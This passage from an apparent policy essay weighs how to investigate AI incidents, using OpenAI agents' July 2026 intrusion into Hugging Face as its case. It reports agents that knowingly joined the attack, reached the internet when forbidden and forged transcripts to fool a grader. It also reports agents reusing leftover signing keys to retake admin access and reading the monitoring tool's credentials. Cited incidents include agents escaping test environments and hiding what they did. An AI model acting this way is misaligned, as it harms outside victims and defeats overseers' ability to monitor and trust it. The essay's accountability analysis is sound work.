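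This arrangement gives companies less reason to fight over the board's conclusions and still lets victims use most of the evidence. A drawback is that the board invites the airline and the manufacturers to help gather facts, because they know the aircraft best, but excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents the victims. The companies can also propose findings, but the board writes the final analysis.

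The board normally publishes the evidence as well, with exceptions such as cockpit audio, which federal law forbids it to release to protect the crew's privacy. In May 2026 it took its whole public database offline after people used AI tools to re-create the voices of pilots killed in a cargo crash, according to Ars Technica's *US scrambles to stop Internet users re-creating dead pilots’ voices* (2026). A developer that published edited records of an attack would face a similar problem, because a capable model might work out the steps that were removed.

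Even good recommendations from an independent board may not become law. By late July 2026, Congress had still not agreed on a law to carry out the board's recommendations on the Washington collision. The House had passed one bill by 396 votes to 10, while the Senate's rival bill had fallen one vote short in the House. The board also depends on the government it sometimes criticises. The Trump administration removed its vice chair in May 2025, as Local 10 reported in *Trump administration abruptly removes the vice chair* (2025).

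### The August reports as reviews

Three days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported growing pressure for a fuller account. OpenAI promised a public technical report and a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. It also let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. The researchers' terms differed from the NTSB's in almost every respect.

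| | NTSB | METR and Redwood researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | The board | OpenAI invited them |
| Who sets the questions | The board | OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven |
| Access to evidence | By subpoena if necessary | Whatever OpenAI chose to share |
| Who controls publication | The board, within legal limits on audio and trade secrets | The researchers, but OpenAI could redact non-public information |
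| Use in a damages suit | The law excludes the board's conclusions | No special rule |

OpenAI limited the investigation by Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It first offered them two days on its premises at the end of July, then invited them back for two days in early August and two in mid-August. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol.

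The investigators' access improved as they worked. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they described the gaps in that set, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. It also let them process ten times as much text per minute. The extra visits led them to expand and revise their report substantially, so a report written after two days would have been much weaker.

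Critics objected that OpenAI had too much control over the investigation for it to be independent. OpenAI could withhold information, refuse further visits or decline to invite outsiders next time. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They write that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outside researchers, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. But they stand by their conclusions, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions apart from the redactions they mark.

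That assurance is valuable, and so is the researchers' openness about the pressure. Despite OpenAI's right to redact, they published that hundreds of agents had knowingly joined an attack, and that they could not rule out that the model doing their analysis had lied. The limits on what they could investigate are much harder to defend, because readers cannot learn from a redaction notice about questions the researchers never asked. They did not examine whether the intrusion was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

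The excluded events were serious too. According to Platformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew attention to the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own research systems, which happened mostly after 13 July. OpenAI says that on 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model, from the same family as its next model, Astra, found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI was about to start selling Astra, and outsiders have only the company's account of the episode.

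Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's technical report omits the exact prompt the agents received. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap by describing what the instructions allowed and prohibited. OpenAI's report is also almost entirely prose, whereas the account Hugging Face published in July was more technical and included lines of code and evidence from its own systems.

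The two reports provide good evidence about the agents but very little about why the company reacted as it did. Most importantly, they don't explain why staff let the agents continue after the warnings of May and June. OpenAI writes that it is separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave during training and testing, so its August report doesn't cover the question. The outside researchers didn't cover it because the company's response was outside their scope.

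In OpenAI's favour, it published facts it could have tried to keep private, including the June decision and the rewards for breaking out of bounds. It also gave outsiders access within ten days of discovering the connection, while its own inquiry was under way. A company that expects only criticism for such disclosures may be less open next time. But OpenAI's openness also depends on its continued goodwill, which matters more when the facts are worse.

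### METR's proposal and Hugging Face's request

METR published its own plan for such investigations on 28 July, one day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. It wants developers to log every incident in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to examine the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, METR had counted 44 incidents in a May report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including cases where agents escaped from test environments, invented results or hid what they had done.

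METR's plan covers what the agents did and why training made them do it. OpenAI agreed to most of the first part, and six of the seven questions in the August investigation closely resemble questions in the plan. The second part was out of scope. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair, and the answer was yes, but it directed attention to a test that others had written, and no question covered the rewards that OpenAI had chosen.

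The researchers also lacked much of the access METR had called for, including to the main research model and the training data. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a quicker, narrower one could establish the basic facts first. The August investigation fits the latter description, so it could have been the first stage of METR's plan. Neither OpenAI nor METR announced a second stage at the time.

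Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has called for a law that would make companies publish their agents' traces, which record what engineers asked the agents to do and what the agents did. OpenAI showed unedited transcripts to the outside researchers but has not released them. The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. The researchers had to paraphrase others.

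Publishing the full transcripts would expose working methods for breaking into software, stolen credentials and other people's private data, and might help competitors copy the model. These risks justify editing the transcripts, but not letting the developer alone decide who sees them. A court can order a company to show confidential records to the other side's lawyers and experts and forbid them to share the contents. Hugging Face could obtain the transcripts this way only if it sued, which it has so far chosen not to do.

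### Subpoenas from the states

State attorneys general can obtain records without waiting for a victim to sue. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents and that Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena some weeks later. Courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence after receiving a preservation demand, but the demand doesn't give anyone access to the documents. A subpoena requires the company to hand over records unless it persuades a court that the subpoena is too broad or that the law protects the material.

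An attorney general who suspects that a company has broken a state law can subpoena relevant records, including those of its internal tests, whether or not the company has released the model involved. The deadline stated in the subpoena is usually weeks away, though disputes can extend it considerably.

But an attorney general is looking for violations of the law, and the company's employees will probably answer through lawyers, which makes it harder for an engineer to describe an honest mistake. The injured party also has no automatic right to see what the state collects. If the state sues, as California has done, a court can issue an injunction requiring the developer to change how it runs its tests. This could prevent further harm, but it would not compensate Hugging Face.

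### Reporting deadlines

Incident-reporting laws require developers to report certain incidents without waiting for a subpoena. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's definitions but has a shorter deadline. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

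| Law | Deadline for a first report | Would it cover the July intrusion? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Uncertain |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | No, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, through GPT-5.6 Sol |

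California's law also covers unreleased models, but its definition of an incident is narrow. One category requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. Two others, loss of control over a model and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the model), count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The intrusion met none of these conditions.

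The remaining category, which fits better, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July agents forged parts of their transcripts to fool a grader. The law makes an exception for tests designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI probably couldn't rely on that exception because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI could argue instead that the agents were deceiving an automated grader and not the company, and that small forgeries did not make a catastrophe more likely. No court appears to have interpreted this provision.

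The European rule has a different gap. As The Next Web points out, its duties apply once a developer has placed a model on the market, and the research model behind most of the attack was never released. But GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, and OpenAI says one of the model's agents ran code on a Hugging Face production server and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. A regulator could treat the intrusion as an incident involving a released model, though OpenAI could reply that the tested version lacked the safeguards of the one it sold. The regulator would also have to show that the harm was serious enough under the act, which lists injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

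A short reporting period doesn't help much if it starts too late. The following table shows when each report would have been due if all three laws had applied, for three possible start dates.

| Start of the deadline | New York | EU code (5 days) | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, when a team had noticed forbidden internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June, when responders traced the network scan to agents | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
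| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. A report based on the May or June warnings could have reached a regulator before then, although California's deadline for reporting the June warning would have fallen a day too late. But the warnings would probably not have counted as incidents, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet suffered serious harm. Laws that require a report only after serious harm do not cover near misses, which proved useful to report in Danish aviation.

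OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it understood what had happened, and told the public the next day. The long delay came earlier. Nine days passed between the break-in and its discovery, and eight weeks between the first warning in May and the public disclosure. Anthropic likewise announced its first three incidents a week after it began looking for them, but months after the earliest had happened. A rule about how fast to report therefore needs a matching duty to monitor, because a developer that doesn't look for incidents has none to report.

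Reports to a regulator may also never reach the victim. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI but did not learn who its attackers were until 20 July, and some victims in Anthropic's incidents hadn't noticed anything. A duty to notify injured parties directly would help such victims more than a confidential report to the state, because it would tell them which passwords to change while changing them could still prevent harm.

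### Protecting the review or protecting the reporter

A developer can try to keep a review confidential by having its lawyers run it. American law protects communications between a company and its lawyers, and much of the material they prepare for an expected lawsuit. OpenAI says the outside experts who worked on its response, including the security company CrowdStrike, were "retained to assist counsel". This could help OpenAI keep their unpublished work from a plaintiff.

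Legal privilege covers what people told the lawyers, but not the underlying facts, so an engineer who saw an alert can't refuse to say so because she also told a lawyer. Whether a report is protected also depends on why the company commissioned it. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for ordinary business reasons. The retailer Target fared better in 2015 because it had run two inquiries. A court protected most of the work done for its lawyers, while the ordinary investigation remained available to the plaintiffs.

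Running two inquiries, one of them protected from disclosure in lawsuits, would suit AI developers reasonably well, but it would tempt them to put everything embarrassing in the protected one. A statute could specify more clearly what is protected. In 2005, Congress protected the analyses of errors that hospitals send to specialised safety organisations but left patients' medical records available in lawsuits. An equivalent law for AI would protect an engineer's interview with reviewers but not the transcripts, the graders, the alerts or the messages that staff sent at the time.

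Suppose a company loses $10 million in a break-in and considers suing. Its chance of winning depends on what evidence it can use.

| Evidence available | Chance of winning | Extra cost of experts | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and the review's conclusions | 60% | $0 | $6.0 million |
| Records only | 50% | $300,000 | $4.7 million |
| Neither | 15% | $300,000 | $1.2 million |

Excluding the review's conclusions costs the victim $1.3 million, and hiding the records as well costs another $3.5 million. The first loss may be acceptable if it makes the review more candid. If a candid review lowers the chance of another $10 million break-in by more than 13 percentage points, it prevents more than $1.3 million in expected harm. But most of that benefit goes to other companies, and the first victim still receives less. Strict liability would ease this conflict because the victim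 would not need the review to prove carelessness.

Protecting the people who report problems takes less away from the victim, because the law could stop an employer from punishing an engineer for an honest report and still let the injured party sue the company. SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An engineer who saw agents reach the internet in May might not have known whether she qualified. SB 53 also has no provision for an employee who reports her own mistake, which is the case Denmark's aviation law was written to cover.

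Such protection would have to cover internal reports as well as reports to the state. It shouldn't extend to executives who knowingly keep a dangerous reward, since they could otherwise escape the consequences by reporting themselves.

### A public investigator for AI

A public body could be independent and have the power to compel access. The nearest American precedent in computer security is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 with members from federal agencies and private companies. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from breaking into officials' email, and criticised the company's security culture. But the board could not issue subpoenas, and some of its members worked for companies with an interest in its findings. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating another series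 of Chinese intrusions.

Congress may create a new version of the review board under a bill reported on 18 November 2026 in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would include incident reporting and independent assessment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes the company's support for compulsory outside audits. However, an audit checks a company's systems in general, while an investigator has to establish why a particular incident happened.

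After the July intrusion, an investigator with subpoena power could have interviewed the on-call staff, examined the training rewards and had experts run the locked research model under supervision. The investigator could also have covered the events after 13 July, with or without OpenAI's agreement. Hugging Face's engineers could have helped gather the facts, as an airline's engineers do in an NTSB investigation, although the NTSB's rules would have kept the company's lawyers out.

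Such a body would need skilled staff who don't depend on the developers for their next job or their computing credits. It would have to choose its cases, because nobody could investigate dozens of incidents a year as thoroughly as an air crash. It would be sensible to investigate fully when an AI system has entered an outsider's systems, and to write shorter reports on near misses.

The main burdens on the injured party would be delay and experts' fees. The NTSB took a year to publish its findings on the Washington collision, and a small company might be unable to wait that long for compensation. The investigator could reduce the delay by releasing the factual record early, as the NTSB often does, and by giving victims the parts that concern them before the rest. Hugging Face would then know what the agents took and what OpenAI had seen beforehand, even if it had to prove without the investigator's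 help that OpenAI had been careless.
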